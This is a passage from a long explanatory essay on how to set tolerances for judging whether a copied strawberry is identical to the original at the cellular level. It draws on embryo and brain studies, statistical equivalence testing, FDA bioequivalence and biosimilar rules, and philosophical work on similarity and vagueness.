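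As with the sea squirts, embryos could have similar geometry without having similar genomes. Ten rabbit embryos and four monkey embryos fell in the same region as the mouse embryos once the team scaled them to the same size. At the eight-cell stage, a mouse embryo and a monkey embryo could match more closely in their cell contacts than two mouse embryos did.

Packings have natural boundaries, but they are not enough to define cell-level identity, because two embryos in the same packing can still differ in the sizes and shapes of their cells. The number of packings also grows so fast with the number of cells that Fabrèges and colleagues could not map them even for 16 cells. Strawberry cells also can't swap places to reach a better arrangement, because walls cement them to their neighbours, so two daughter cells stay in the wrong positions if a division puts them there.

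### Regular organs from irregular cells

Fabrèges and colleagues also found that differences in division timing can be useful. When they made the cells divide closer to the same time, the embryos packed less tightly, and more cells ended up in the wrong place. Plant researchers have found something similar in sepals, which enclose a flower before it opens.

In 2016 Lilan Hong and colleagues studied the sepals of *Arabidopsis*, which are close to ideal natural duplicates because two flowers on one plant have the same genome and the four sepals of a flower need to be about the same size to close the bud. The finished sepals have very regular sizes and shapes, but their cells are far from identical. Neighbouring cells grow at quite different rates, and each cell's rate changes over time.

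Hong and colleagues searched for mutants with irregular sepals and found some that lacked a working copy of the gene *FtsH4*. Live imaging showed that neighbouring cells in these mutants grew at more similar rates than in ordinary plants. The team concluded that ordinary sepals are regular because fast and slow growth average out, both between neighbouring cells and over time. In the mutants, whole patches grow fast or slow together, so there is less averaging. The mutants also accumulated reactive forms of oxygen too early, so their sepals stopped growing at less consistent times.

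The statistics behind this are simple. Suppose cell volumes vary by a fraction v of their average, and the volumes of any two cells in an organ have a correlation of ρ. Then the average volume in an organ of n cells varies between organs by

v × √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n]

With v at 30 percent, if the cells vary independently (ρ = 0), the average over the 1.96 million cells of a 'Tristar' strawberry varies by only about 0.02 percent. If ρ is 0.01, the average varies by 3 percent, and adding more cells hardly reduces that. Averaging removes differences particular to each cell, but not those shared by all the cells in a fruit because it got more sun or sugar.

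Animals with the same genetic background can also differ in cell number. In zebrafish embryos, a small group of cells later sets up the difference between left and right. The number of cells in this group varies a lot by chance, even among fish with the same background. At raised temperatures, embryos with few of these cells are much more likely to have organs on the wrong side.

Some neurons in a fruit fly's brain can be matched one to one with neurons in another fly's brain, while others can be matched only by type. In 2024 Philipp Schlegel and colleagues compared a wiring diagram of a whole fruit-fly brain, with about 140,000 neurons, to an earlier diagram of part of another fly's brain. They could match nearly all the neurons in the partial diagram by shape. Many types consist of a single neuron on each side of the brain, so the match was sometimes cell by cell. Other types, such as the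 Kenyon cells that store memories of smells, contain many neurons. One fly had roughly a third more Kenyon cells than the other, so many of those cells could not have had a counterpart.

A connection in one fly's brain had a better than 90 percent chance of appearing in the other's if it had more than ten synapses (the junctions where neurons pass signals) or supplied more than 1 percent of the receiving neuron's input. Weaker connections were less likely to appear in both brains, and the same was true of small contacts in the worms.

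Schlegel and colleagues also could not reliably find, in the whole brain, about a third of the cell types that researchers had proposed from the partial one. They therefore suggested a new definition of a cell type as a group of cells that are each more like cells in another brain than like any other cell in their own. This is stricter than clustering the cells of one individual, because a type has to appear in more than one individual. The definition could also help with the strawberry's uncertain cell types, if someone compared several fruits.

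### Two strawberries from one plant

Nobody seems to have compared two fruits cell by cell. Cheng and Breen's totals and averages can't show whether a particular cell has a counterpart in another fruit. Setting up the comparison would take only two strawberries from the same plant. Growers already know that such fruits can differ a lot. The first flower to open in a cluster usually gives the largest strawberry, and later flowers give smaller ones.

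Growing them to the same size wouldn't make their cells match. Suppose each division has a 1 in 1,000 chance (an invented figure) of going in a different direction from its counterpart. An animal that needs about 1,000 divisions would have no such errors 37 percent of the time. A strawberry that needs 1.96 million divisions would have about 2,000 errors, and its chance of having none is a decimal with about 850 zeros before the first nonzero digit. Early errors would displace the most cells, because every descendant of a misplaced cell would be out of place too.

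Variation in timing would make counterpart cells differ even if every division went in the right direction. In the mouse embryos, the variance in timing grew in proportion to the number of rounds of division, as expected if each cell times its divisions independently. If the length of a cell cycle varies by 10 percent, the timing is off by about 17 percent of a cycle after three rounds, and by about 46 percent after the roughly 21 rounds needed to get from one cell to two million. Two counterpart cells would then typically be about two-thirds of a cycle apart, so when division stopped, one would often have divided once more than the other. Plant cells may coordinate their divisions better than mouse cells do, but they would have to coordinate them very closely to avoid this mismatch.

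The known cases of cell-by-cell sameness come from small embryos, a worm with about a thousand cells, and part of the fly brain. There is no sign of an invariant lineage in a strawberry. One is physically possible in an organ with millions of cells, but the fruit has no obvious need for it, since its flesh can swell, ripen and attract animals with its cells in many arrangements.

The cells of two strawberries from one plant can match only statistically, in the proportions of cell types, the typical size of cells in each layer, and how those cells are spaced. Even these statistics will match only roughly unless the fruits also had the same position in the cluster and the same growing conditions. Most cells in one strawberry have no true counterpart in its sibling, so a copy that matched the original cell for cell would be more like it than any sibling is. Measurements of siblings could therefore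 help to set tolerances for the statistics, but they would be much less useful for setting a tolerance on the position of an individual cell.

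## Where can a tolerance come from?

The first section's 5 percent tolerance on cell volume was invented, and nobody could prove that 3 or 8 percent would be wrong. A tolerance would be easier to defend if it were based on something measurable, such as how closely an instrument's repeated readings agree, how much siblings vary, how fast the original changes on its plate, or how large a difference must be to affect anything later.

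### What the instrument can't tell apart

Measuring one cell's volume twice will rarely give exactly the same result. *On Selecting Distance Metrics in n-Dimensional Normed Vector Spaces of Cells* (Bell, 2022) uses the standard distinction between technical and biological replicates. Technical replicates are repeated measurements of the same sample, so they differ only by measurement error. Biological replicates are measurements of distinct samples, so they also include natural variation. Under the simplest rule, a copy passes if it differs from the original by no more than technical replicates differ from each other.

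A tolerance can come from measurement error. Suppose repeated measurements of one cell's volume have a standard deviation of 1 percent. The difference between two measurements then has a standard deviation of √2 × 1, or 1.4 percent, and 95 percent of such differences are below 2.8 percent, which becomes the tolerance. Even in a perfect copy of a 'Tristar' fruit, about 98,000 of the 1.96 million cells would exceed this tolerance by chance, so the rule also needs a limit on how many cells may fail.

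If the laboratory buys a microscope whose readings vary by only 0.1 percent, the tolerance drops to 0.28 percent. In a copy whose cells are all 1 percent too large, about 89 percent of the cells would pass with the old microscope and practically none with the new one. The laboratory could also reach the same tolerance with the old microscope by averaging 100 readings of each cell, which cuts the error to a tenth.

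Another problem with the rule is that anyone who wants a copy to pass has a reason to use a less precise test. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), by contrast, warns drug makers that a highly variable test may miss small but significant differences, and encourages them to develop more precise ones.

If measurement error sets the tolerance, naming the instrument and the number of readings would keep the standard fixed, but someone would have to choose both. Measurement error is more useful as a lower limit on the tolerance. If the tolerance is smaller than the error, the original can fail a comparison with itself.

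### As close as a sibling

A second rule sets the tolerance from biological replicates. The laboratory measures several strawberries from the same plant, and the copy passes if it differs from the original no more than these siblings usually differ from each other. Once the instrument's error is small compared with the differences between siblings, a better instrument hardly changes the result.

In *Strawberry fruit skins are far more permeable to osmotic water uptake*, Hurtado, Grimm and colleagues (2021) measured how easily water vapour escapes through the skins of 104 ripe 'Clery' strawberries. This property, called permeance, averaged 4.9 billionths of a metre per second, with a standard deviation of 30.9 percent of the average. Individual skins ranged from 2.1 to 9.1. The fruits probably came from many plants, but growers propagate a cultivar by cloning, so the fruits should be about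 as similar genetically as siblings.

The distribution of permeances was symmetric on a logarithmic scale, so it makes sense to compare them as ratios. Their natural logarithms have a standard deviation of about 0.30, so the difference between the logarithms for two randomly picked fruits has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.30, or about 0.43. In 95 percent of pairs, this difference is below 0.84, meaning the permeances differ by less than a factor of about 2.3. With that factor as the tolerance, a copy that lost water twice as fast as the original would pass.

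This rule is too lax for "identical". On any one feature, it accepts 95 percent of siblings by design, and a copy should be closer to the original than a sibling is. Testing more features helps. If features varied independently, only 66 percent of siblings would pass on all of eight features, and 0.6 percent on all of 100. But features of a fruit tend to vary together, so the real pass rates would probably be higher. A copy could also pass while differing from the original on every feature by as much as an ordinary sibling does.

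A stricter version could allow only a tenth of the natural spread. For permeance, this would reduce the allowed difference from a factor of 2.3 to about 9 percent, but someone would have to pick that fraction. Someone also has to choose the siblings. The tolerance will probably differ depending on whether the fruits come from one cluster, one plant or one field, and including a few shrivelled fruits would widen it.

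### The original an hour later

A picked strawberry keeps changing, so it soon stops matching its own earlier measurements. If we would still count it as a match for itself an hour from now, it seems fair to accept a copy that differs from it by no more than the strawberry changes in that hour.

Most of the early change in weight is water loss, which Hurtado and colleagues' measurements make it possible to estimate:

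water lost per second = permeance × surface area × density of water × difference in water activity

Water activity is about 1 inside the fruit and 0.5 in air at 50 percent humidity. An 11.5-gram strawberry, treated as a sphere, has a surface area of about 25 square centimetres. With an average 'Clery' skin, it would lose about 22 milligrams of water an hour at 22 °C, or 0.19 percent of its weight. If all its cells shrank in proportion, their volumes would differ from the original record by more than 5 percent after a little over a day.

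Storage conditions make a large difference. The first two rows of the table come from this calculation, and the next two come from the packaging study *Biodegradable Tea Saponin/Xylan/PVA Composite Films with Antibacterial and Antioxidant Properties*. The last row is a result for white Chilean strawberries that *Physicochemical Quality, Polyphenol Profiles, and Postharvest Performance of Florida Pearl®* cites from earlier work.

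| Time and conditions | Weight lost |
|---|---|
| 1 hour at 22 °C and 50% humidity | 0.2% |
| 1 day at 22 °C and 50% humidity | 4.5% |
| 10 days in polyethylene | 4.0% |
| 10 days unsealed | 29.1% |
| 8 days at 2 °C, then 2 days at 20 °C | 27% |

So this rule needs a stated time and stated conditions. It also sets a wider tolerance for originals that lose weight faster, which makes them easier to copy. By the same calculation, a fruit with the least permeable skin in Hurtado and colleagues' sample would lose 1.9 percent of its weight in a day, and one with the most permeable skin would lose 8.4 percent.

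Drift also has a direction. In dry air a strawberry only loses water, so an hour's drift is no reason to accept a copy that is too heavy. A strawberry lying in water gains weight instead. When Hurtado and colleagues immersed 'Clery' strawberries, the fruit gained roughly 90 to 125 milligrams an hour.

One advantage of the rule is that it is strict about whatever is stable in the original. In a ripe strawberry, the number of cells and which cells are neighbours hardly change for a while, so a copy with missing cells would fail, even though sibling strawberries can differ by many thousands of cells. Protein counts, which fluctuate from hour to hour, would get a wide tolerance. This is close to what "cellular but not molecular" seems to require.

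But the rule can't rest on the original still being numerically the same strawberry an hour later, because it will also be the same strawberry in ten days, when it may be 29 percent lighter. Someone has to judge separately whether an hour's change is small enough to ignore.

The time it takes to read the original does provide a practical basis for a tolerance. If reading takes six hours, the original will lose about 1.1 percent of its weight in that time at the rate above. A tighter tolerance on weight would be meaningless unless the laboratory can stop the loss or correct for it. Like measurement error, this loss sets a minimum tolerance but doesn't determine how much more to allow.

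### Differences that matter later

The behaviour rule for a cell's interior counts a feature only if changing it would change what happens later. A laboratory can use the same idea to set a tolerance. It chooses a later outcome and the largest acceptable change in it, then works out how much the features can differ without exceeding that change.

For example, suppose the copy's weight loss must stay within half a percentage point of the original's. If the copy's skin is 10 percent more permeable, it loses 10 percent more water. Over one day, the original loses 4.5 percent of its weight, so the copy's permeance can differ by up to 11 percent (0.5 ÷ 4.5). Over three days at the same rate, the original loses 13.6 percent, and the tolerance on permeance shrinks to 3.7 percent.

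Someone still has to pick the tolerance by hand, but it now applies to weight instead of skin permeance. That can be an improvement, since a shopkeeper may know what difference in weight matters but not what difference in permeance does.

With many features, the calculation needs a model of how they jointly affect the outcomes. Suppose a model has several parameters and predicts several measurable outcomes. One way to define the distance between two settings of the parameters is

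d² = Σ (Δyᵢ ÷ σᵢ)²

Here Δyᵢ is the change in outcome i, and σᵢ is the error in measuring it. For small changes in the parameters, this becomes

d² ≈ Σ Fⱼₖ δⱼ δₖ

where δⱼ is the change in parameter j, and the sum runs over every pair of parameters. The table of numbers F is the Fisher information matrix. Its entries are large when a small change in the parameters would be easy to detect in the outcomes.

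A simple example is a cell that makes a protein at one rate and breaks it down at another. The protein settles at a level proportional to the production rate divided by the breakdown rate. If both rates rise by 10 percent, the level stays the same. If production rises by 10 percent and breakdown falls by 10 percent, the level rises by 22 percent. Measured in units of a 10 percent measurement error, the distance is 0 in the first case and about 2 in the second, although each rate changed by 10 percent in both.

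Measuring another outcome can reveal a difference that doesn't show in the protein's level. The time the level takes to settle depends only on the breakdown rate. If the laboratory also measures that time, with an error of 50 percent, raising both rates gives a distance of about 0.2, which is still about ten times smaller than the other distance.

### Stiff and sloppy combinations

Such uneven sensitivity seems to be normal in biology. In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (2007), Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues examined 17 published models of processes such as metabolism and daily rhythms. The models had from about ten to more than 200 parameters. For each model, they calculated how much changing the parameters would change the amounts of all its molecules over time. They squared and averaged these changes, much as in the distance above.

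The parameter settings at a given distance from the published one form an ellipsoid, roughly a stretched ball with one dimension per parameter. Its short axes are "stiff" combinations of parameters, where a small change has a large effect, and its long axes are "sloppy" combinations, where even a large change has little effect. In all but one of the models, the longest axis was more than 1,000 times as long as the shortest. A model that could tolerate a change of only 0.1 percent in its stiffest combination could therefore tolerate a change by a factor of about 2.7 in its sloppiest, as long as the approximation held that far.

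The axes rarely lined up with single parameters, which is a problem for a criterion that gives each feature its own tolerance. In the protein example, a copy with both rates doubled would have the same protein level as the original, but a 10 percent tolerance on each rate would reject it. The same tolerance would accept a copy with production 10 percent too high and breakdown 10 percent too low, even though its protein level would be 22 percent too high. Narrowing the tolerances enough to exclude the second copy would also reject more copies whose rates had changed together and left the level the same.

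An earlier model of how cells respond to growth signals had 48 parameters, which researchers fitted to 68 data points. Each parameter remained uncertain by a factor of more than 50, yet the model made usefully precise predictions, some of which the researchers confirmed by experiment. Gutenkunst and colleagues analysed what happens when each parameter is measured directly instead, and found that a single imprecise value could often ruin the predictions.

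Gutenkunst and colleagues counted changes in molecules as behaviour. To apply this approach to a strawberry at the cell level, we would instead have to count outcomes such as cell size, firmness and how long the fruit lasts. We would also need a model linking those outcomes to the features of two million cells, which nobody seems to have built.

Even with such a model, someone would have to choose how large a distance to allow. Gutenkunst and colleagues found that the sensitivities were spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no clear break between combinations that matter and those that don't.

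### Failing to find a difference

A laboratory has to show that the copy is within the tolerance, whatever the tolerance is based on. In an ordinary statistical test, the laboratory assumes that there is no difference and rejects that assumption only if the data make it implausible. A laboratory that takes too few measurements or uses a poor instrument will therefore often find no significant difference between objects that differ greatly.

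Equivalence testing starts from the opposite assumption, that the difference is larger than the tolerance, and passes the copy only if the data rule this out. The usual method consists of two one-sided tests. One rules out a copy that is too far below the original, and the other a copy that is too far above. If each test has a 5 percent chance of wrongly passing a copy exactly at its limit, passing both is the same as having the whole 90 percent confidence interval inside the tolerance. (The interval is the range of differences that fit the data reasonably well.)

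The table uses invented measurements of average cell volume and a tolerance of 5 percent in either direction. The standard error is the uncertainty in the measured difference.

| Measured difference | Standard error | 90% confidence interval | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | −2.9% to 6.9% | No difference found | Fail |
| 2% | 0.5% | 1.2% to 2.8% | Difference found | Pass |
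| 0.5% | 1% | −1.1% to 2.1% | No difference found | Pass |

The copy in the first row shouldn't pass, because it might match the original but might also be almost 7 percent off. The copy in the second row almost certainly differs from the original, but by little enough to accept.

This removes the advantage of measuring badly, because a noisier instrument widens the interval and makes it harder for the copy to pass. But the 5 percent tolerance has to come from outside the test.

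### How drug regulators choose a margin

Drug regulators use equivalence tests to decide whether a generic drug can replace the original. For most pills, researchers give volunteers both products and measure the drug's peak concentration in the blood and the total exposure over time. For each measure, they divide the generic's average by the original's. The 90 percent confidence interval for this ratio usually has to lie between 80 and 125 percent. These limits are symmetrical for ratios because 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25.

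The whole interval has to fit within the range, so a generic whose measured average is 20 percent below the original's would fail. The FDA still uses this range and asks for the interval to two decimal places, so its lower end can be 80.00 percent but not 79.99 percent.

According to FDA's draft *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022), the range generally rests on the clinical judgement that products outside it should not reach the market. The final version, *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2026), came out in May and replaced guidance from 2001. It covers special methods for drugs that vary a lot even within the same person, and for drugs where a small change in dose could be life-threatening. For both groups, the agency adjusts the limits using the measured variability of the original drug.

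Comparing averages can miss a difference in spread. FDA (2012), in guidance for an inhaled form of the drug budesonide that it revised in December 2025, uses a formula that includes both:

[(μT − μR)² + (σT² − σR²)] ÷ σR² ≤ θ

The μ's are the averages of the test and reference products on a logarithmic scale, the σ's are their standard deviations, and θ is the limit. If the reference product varies very little, a fixed value replaces σR² in the denominator so that the test doesn't become impossibly strict. The formula would work oddly for strawberries, because a copy with unusually uniform cells would make the second term negative, which could offset an error in average cell size.

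Biosimilars, which imitate drugs made in living cells, are a closer parallel to the strawberry. Even the original product varies between manufacturing batches, or lots. Goodwin's *FDA Draft Guidance Describes FDA’s Current Thinking on Evaluating Analytical Similarity* (2017), a law firm's summary, describes a plan to rank a drug's properties by their risk to patients and test them in three tiers. The riskiest properties would get an equivalence test, the middle tier would be checked against a range based on the original's lots, and the rest would be compared by eye.

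The equivalence test required the averages of the two products to be within 1.5 standard deviations of each other, with the standard deviation taken from the original's lots. Chow, Song and Bai (2016), in *Analytical Similarity Assessment in Biosimilar Studies*, say that the FDA based the 1.5 on simulations and "internal scientific input". They also suggest how the number might have arisen. The agency planned for a true difference of one-eighth of a standard deviation, and they note that 1.125 is halfway between 1 and 1.25, the upper limit for generic drugs. They then add 0.25 to the 1.25 to allow for an unlucky choice of lot, which gives 1.5. This treats a ratio of averages as if it were a number of standard deviations, so it is a weak justification for the 1.5, though it helps explain the choice.

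Chow and colleagues also object that the margin depends on which lots the company happens to test. With ten lots, the estimated standard deviation can easily be 25 percent too high or too low, and the margin changes with it. If a company buys unusually consistent lots, its product is more likely to fail. The original product could even fail against itself if someone set the margin from its more consistent lots and then tested the more variable ones.

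Drug companies made similar complaints. *Evaluating Analytical Similarity*, a report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), quotes Pfizer's objection that the FDA's draft didn't address how to choose a biologically or clinically meaningful margin. The FDA withdrew the draft in June 2018, after comments about the number of lots and the statistical methods (FDA, 2018).

The FDA's current guidance, finalized in September 2025, makes equivalence testing optional for these comparisons. It mainly suggests a "quality range", which is the original's average plus or minus a set number of standard deviations. The number is usually 3, though some high-risk properties may need a lower one. A property generally supports similarity if enough of the new product's lots, for instance 90 percent, fall within the range.

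The agency says the company should test at least ten lots of the original and generally leave out expired ones, because they could make the original seem more variable than it is. It also says the criteria should reflect effects on patients as well as the range observed in the original.

Measuring consequences isn't always the better test. In October 2025 the agency proposed dropping many of the trials that compare how well a biosimilar and its original work in patients. RAPS (2026) reports broad support for the proposal from industry groups, one of which agreed that laboratory comparison is generally more sensitive than such a trial. A strawberry test might have the same problem, since two fruits could last equally long on a plate even if their cells had easily measurable differences.

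The quality range suits the legal standard for biosimilars, which requires products to be "highly similar" but allows minor differences in inactive components. It would be far too wide for testing whether two strawberries are identical. For the skins of the 'Clery' strawberries, three standard deviations either side of the average gives a range from 0.4 to 9.4, which includes all 104 fruits.

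## Does any choice avoid an arbitrary cutoff?

Measurement error, siblings, drift and later consequences all narrow the range of sensible tolerances, but none of them yields a single number. A critic could object that a finished criterion's features and weights are arbitrary, since another choice would change which strawberries count as alike. Even a critic who accepts the features and weights could object that the cutoff is arbitrary. These objections need separate answers, because the cutoff needs its own justification however good the list of features is, and it can't make up for leaving out an important one.

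### Counting shared properties

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the best-known case against features in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972). If two things are similar when they share at least one property, then everything is similar to everything else, because any two things share something. If they have to share every property, no two things are similar. Counting shared properties can't show that the copy is more like the original than a pebble is, because any two things share exactly as many properties as any other two.

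The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved this in the 1960s. He called it the theorem of the ugly duckling, because it implies that an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

Suppose a world contains only the original, the copy and a pebble, and treat a property as the group of things that have it. Three things can form eight groups: one with no members, three with one member, three with two, and one with all three. Any two of the things belong together in exactly two of these groups, their own pair and the group of three. By this count, the copy is no more like the original than the pebble is.

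The proof works for any number of things, n. A group that contains a given pair can include or leave out each of the other n − 2 things, so every pair shares exactly 2ⁿ⁻² groups.

The proof can be given without assuming that belonging to the pair "original and pebble" is a real property. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, gives a version that counts descriptions instead, including those built with "and", "or" and "not". If the number of descriptions is finite, any two things that differ at all share a third of the descriptions that fit either of them.

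Choosing a few basic features and ignoring their combinations is still arbitrary, because logic doesn't determine which features are basic. For example, we could treat "rolid" as basic, where a strawberry is rolid if it is either red and solid or white and hollow.

| Strawberry | Red | Solid | Rolid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Red copy | Yes | No | No |
| White copy | No | No | Yes |

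If the features are "red" and "solid", the red copy has one error and the white copy has two, so the red copy is closer. If they are "solid" and "rolid", the white copy is closer. If all three features count, the copies tie. Someone who started with "solid" and "rolid" could define "red" as being either both solid and rolid or neither, just as "rolid" is defined from "red" and "solid", so its definition alone doesn't make "rolid" a trick.

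*Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) treats the ugly duckling theorem and Goodman's invented colour "grue" as examples of the same type of relativity. Something is grue if it is green and was observed before a certain date, or if it is blue and was not observed before then. In an essay on natural kinds, Quine (1969) likewise argued that counting shared properties only shifts the problem to deciding what counts as a property.

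Goodman considers counting only important properties, but argues that importance depends on context. At an airport, a spectator may compare bags by shape and colour, a pilot by weight, and a passenger by owner and destination.

This is a strong argument against the idea that things are similar before anyone chooses which features to compare. It is weaker against a written criterion, which names its features. Goodman also objects that once we say how two things are similar, the word "similar" adds nothing. In the same way, "identical at the cellular level" would just be short for a list of features and tolerances. A laboratory can accept that, because the list is what it needs. Similarly, Goodman holds that two performances are of the same symphony if both comply with the score, however different they sound. But someone has to write the score, just as someone has to choose the laboratory's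 features and tolerances.

### Does nature supply the list?

Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, agrees that properties in general are no help, since even utterly dissimilar things share infinitely many of them. He proposes that some properties are natural, and that things resemble each other because they share these. Natural properties are also the ones relevant to what things can cause, and naturalness comes in degrees. On this view, "red" is presumably more natural than "rolid". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* explains that such a difference is supposed to be objective, so it would hold even if nobody had ever cared about colour.

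It is hard to give general rules for which properties are natural. David Armstrong, whose theory inspired Lewis, accepted combinations with "and" as genuine properties but rejected combinations with "or". Blumson, following John Bacon, shows that these rules leave each thing with only one property. Suppose "red" and "round" are both genuine properties of a strawberry. Then "red and round" is genuine too. Being red is equivalent to being "red, or red and round", which combines two genuine properties with "or", so "red" can't be genuine.

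Blumson instead keeps every property and gives each a weight. A combination with "and" weighs at least as much as its parts, and a combination with "or" no more than its parts. Quantities are still a problem. Cells with volumes of 100 and 104 units share infinitely many properties, such as being between 99 and 105 units and being between 99 and 104.9, so the total weight of what they share is infinite. A criterion can avoid this problem by measuring the difference in volume directly. But Blumson leaves open whether the weights reflect objective naturalness or only human judgements of importance, which anyone accused of choosing features arbitrarily would need to know.

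*Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (2025) proposes giving a property more weight if a shorter computer program can generate the set of things that have it, so the weights don't rely on anyone's sense of importance. "Rolid" would normally need a longer program than "red". But the length depends on the programming language. In a language with "solid" and "rolid" built in, "red" would need the longer program.

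Lewis looked to fundamental physics for the perfectly natural properties, so "cell" is not one of them. He counted other properties as less natural the longer their definitions in terms of the perfectly natural ones, and a definition of "cell" in terms of mass and charge would be enormous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a worry that many useful properties have only infinite definitions of this kind, which would make them all equally natural. If "cell" is one of these, it may be no more natural than "cell or cell-sized air gap".

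"Cell" is a better candidate for a natural kind, a category that reflects a real division in nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* explains that on some views a kind has an essence, a set of properties that all its members and nothing else must have, while on others it is a cluster of properties. An essence for "cell" is hard to find even within one strawberry. Requiring a living membrane would exclude the dead cells that carry water, and requiring a nucleus would exclude the cells that carry sugar, which lose theirs as they mature. Plant cells are also not fully separate, since fine channels through their walls connect the living contents of neighbouring cells.

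The cluster view fits cells better. Most cells have a membrane, a genome and their own metabolism, and come from the division of an earlier cell. These properties are causally linked. For example, a living cell that loses its membrane soon loses its metabolism. In *Natural Kindness*, Slater (2015) proposes a more general account based on how kinds help us gain knowledge. "Cell" seems to qualify as a kind on that account too, because knowing that something is a cell lets a biologist predict a lot about it.

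So there is a good reason to divide a strawberry into cells rather than, say, cubes a tenth of a millimetre wide. But that reason doesn't settle whether the orientation of cells should count, or how a 5 percent error in volume compares with a missing contact between two cells.

### Trading one feature against another

The weighting formula for combining features assumes that a small enough error in one feature can make up for a larger error in another. Morreau (2010), in *It Simply Does Not Add Up*, argues that similarities generally don't trade off like this. If someone who resembles you gains a little weight, how much closer to yours would their temperature have to be to restore the resemblance? Morreau doubts that this question has even a rough answer.

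It is hard to do without such exchange rates. One alternative is to say that a copy is closer if it does better on most features, but this can lead in a circle, as in a case adapted from Morreau:

| Feature | Closest | Next | Furthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Copy X | Copy Y | Copy Z |
| Position | Copy Y | Copy Z | Copy X |
| Contacts | Copy Z | Copy X | Copy Y |

If the copy that is better on most features wins, three copies can form a circle. X beats Y on volume and contacts, Y beats Z on volume and position, and Z beats X on position and contacts. Ranking the features by importance avoids the circle. But if volume ranks first, a copy whose volumes are better by 0.001 percent would beat one with far better positions and contacts.

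Arrow's impossibility theorem, which economists developed to study voting, shows that this problem is general. Suppose a method compares at least three copies using only their order on each feature. Suppose it also handles every possible set of orders, follows the features when they all agree, and compares any two copies without considering the others. Then one feature must be a "dictator" that always overrules the rest.

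Kroedel and Huber, in *Counterfactual Dependence and Arrow*, escape this result by using numbers instead of orders, because a weighted sum of numbers need not have a dictator. The weights don't have to be exact. In their example, a university department compares job candidates by their publications. Forty articles should count for more than a book, and a book for more than two articles. Any whole-number weight from 3 to 39 articles per book gives the right order in both cases.

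Kroedel and Huber also think rough exchange rates exist. If someone heavier and much hotter than you gained a kilogram, they would have to cool only a little to resemble you as much as before, but if they gained 100 kilograms, they would have to cool a great deal. On this view, the difficulty of giving exact rates is ordinary vagueness. This seems right for strawberries, since few people would accept losing half the contacts for a 1 percent improvement in volume. Rough rates still leave a range of acceptable weights.

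Morreau allows people to make up exchange rates in some cases, such as judging whether a car rebuilt with parts from the one James Dean wrecked is authentic. Car enthusiasts and their lawyers may be the ones to decide how many original parts that takes. Morreau objects to made-up rates where they would determine facts such as whether you could have been taller. The strawberry question is much more like the question about the car.

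Giving each feature its own tolerance removes the need to add features up. But the tolerances still act partly as weights, because halving the tolerance on volume makes errors in volume count twice as much relative to other errors.

### Twenty-five small steps

Even if everyone accepts the features and weights, a cutoff can allow a chain of matches between two objects that don't match each other. Suppose the tolerance on census distance is 0.05, on a scale where two strawberries with no cell types in common are at a distance of 1. A laboratory makes a series of strawberries, each time replacing another 4 percent of the original cells with cells of types that the original lacks. Each strawberry is 0.04 from the one before, so the two match. After 25 steps, the last strawberry has no cell type in common with the original.

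As with the three cells in the first section, comparing each strawberry with the original would reveal the drift, here at the second replacement. But any transitive rule that matches each strawberry with the next must also match the first with the last, 25 steps away.

Sorting strawberries into bins would restore transitivity. Suppose two strawberries count as identical if both have less than 5 percent of their cells replaced, or both have between 5 and 10 percent, and so on. Then strawberries with 4.9 and 5.1 percent replaced don't match, although those with 5.1 and 9.9 percent do.

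The French mathematician Henri Poincaré described the same pattern in *Science and Hypothesis* (1902). A person holding weights may be unable to tell 10 grams from 11, or 11 from 12, yet easily tell 10 from 12. Poincaré wrote this as A = B, B = C, A < C, and called it the formula of the physical continuum, meaning the continuum as we experience it. He thought mathematicians had invented their own continuum to remove the apparent contradiction. On a scale of exact numbers, all three weights differ, and the senses fail to detect the smaller differences.

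In the 1960s the British mathematician Christopher Zeeman formalized this pattern as a tolerance space, a set with a relation that holds between each thing and itself and works in both directions, but need not be transitive. The 26 strawberries, including the original, form a tolerance space. The largest groups whose members all match one another are the 25 pairs of neighbours, and every strawberry except the first and last belongs to two of them. A laboratory can therefore list the strawberries that match a given original, but matching doesn't sort all strawberries into separate kinds.

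### Where a vague word stops applying

With smaller steps, the series becomes the sorites paradox, or paradox of the heap. If one more wrong cell can never make an identical copy non-identical, as seems to be the case, then a copy of a 'Tristar' fruit would still be identical after all 1.96 million cells had become wrong, one at a time. Philosophers disagree about where this reasoning fails, and their theories suggest different ways to write a criterion. As an invented example, suppose everyone accepts a copy with up to 100 wrong cells and rejects one with more than 200,000.

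Timothy Williamson argues in *Vagueness* (1994) that a vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can know. For example, "identical" might apply to copies with up to 31,407 wrong cells and no more. The boundary depends on how people use the word, in ways too complicated to trace. To know which side a copy is on, a judge would also have to be reliable about very similar copies, and nobody is that reliable close to the boundary. On this view, a committee that sets a cutoff of 20,000 can't find out whether that number fits the word's ordinary meaning. If the committee wants to be safe in calling every copy that passes identical, it should choose a number near 100.

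Supervaluationists hold that a vague word has many acceptable sharpenings, or ways of making its meaning precise. Here, each sharpening of "identical" is a cutoff somewhere from 100 to 200,000 wrong cells. On their view, a statement is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. So "this copy is identical" is true of a copy with 50 wrong cells, false of one with 300,000, and neither true nor false of one with 20,000. A criterion based on this theory would classify each copy as pass, fail or undecided. But this replaces one cutoff with two, and nobody could show that the range should start at exactly 100 or end at exactly 200,000.

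Degree theorists let truth vary between 0 and 1. The claim that the copy is identical might be completely true up to 100 wrong cells and then become steadily less true, reaching 0 at 200,000. With 20,000 wrong cells, it would be 0.90 true. Each extra wrong cell lowers the truth by only about 0.000005, which explains why every step in the paradox seems harmless. A criterion based on this view would report a score, but nobody could show that 0.90 is more accurate than 0.85, and the steady decline is only one of many possible curves.

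The committee cannot derive a number from any of these theories. A cutoff of 20,000 could differ from a boundary that already existed only on Williamson's view. On the supervaluationist view, the cutoff is one of many acceptable ways to make a vague phrase precise, which fairly describes what a written criterion does.

### Ways to avoid drawing a line

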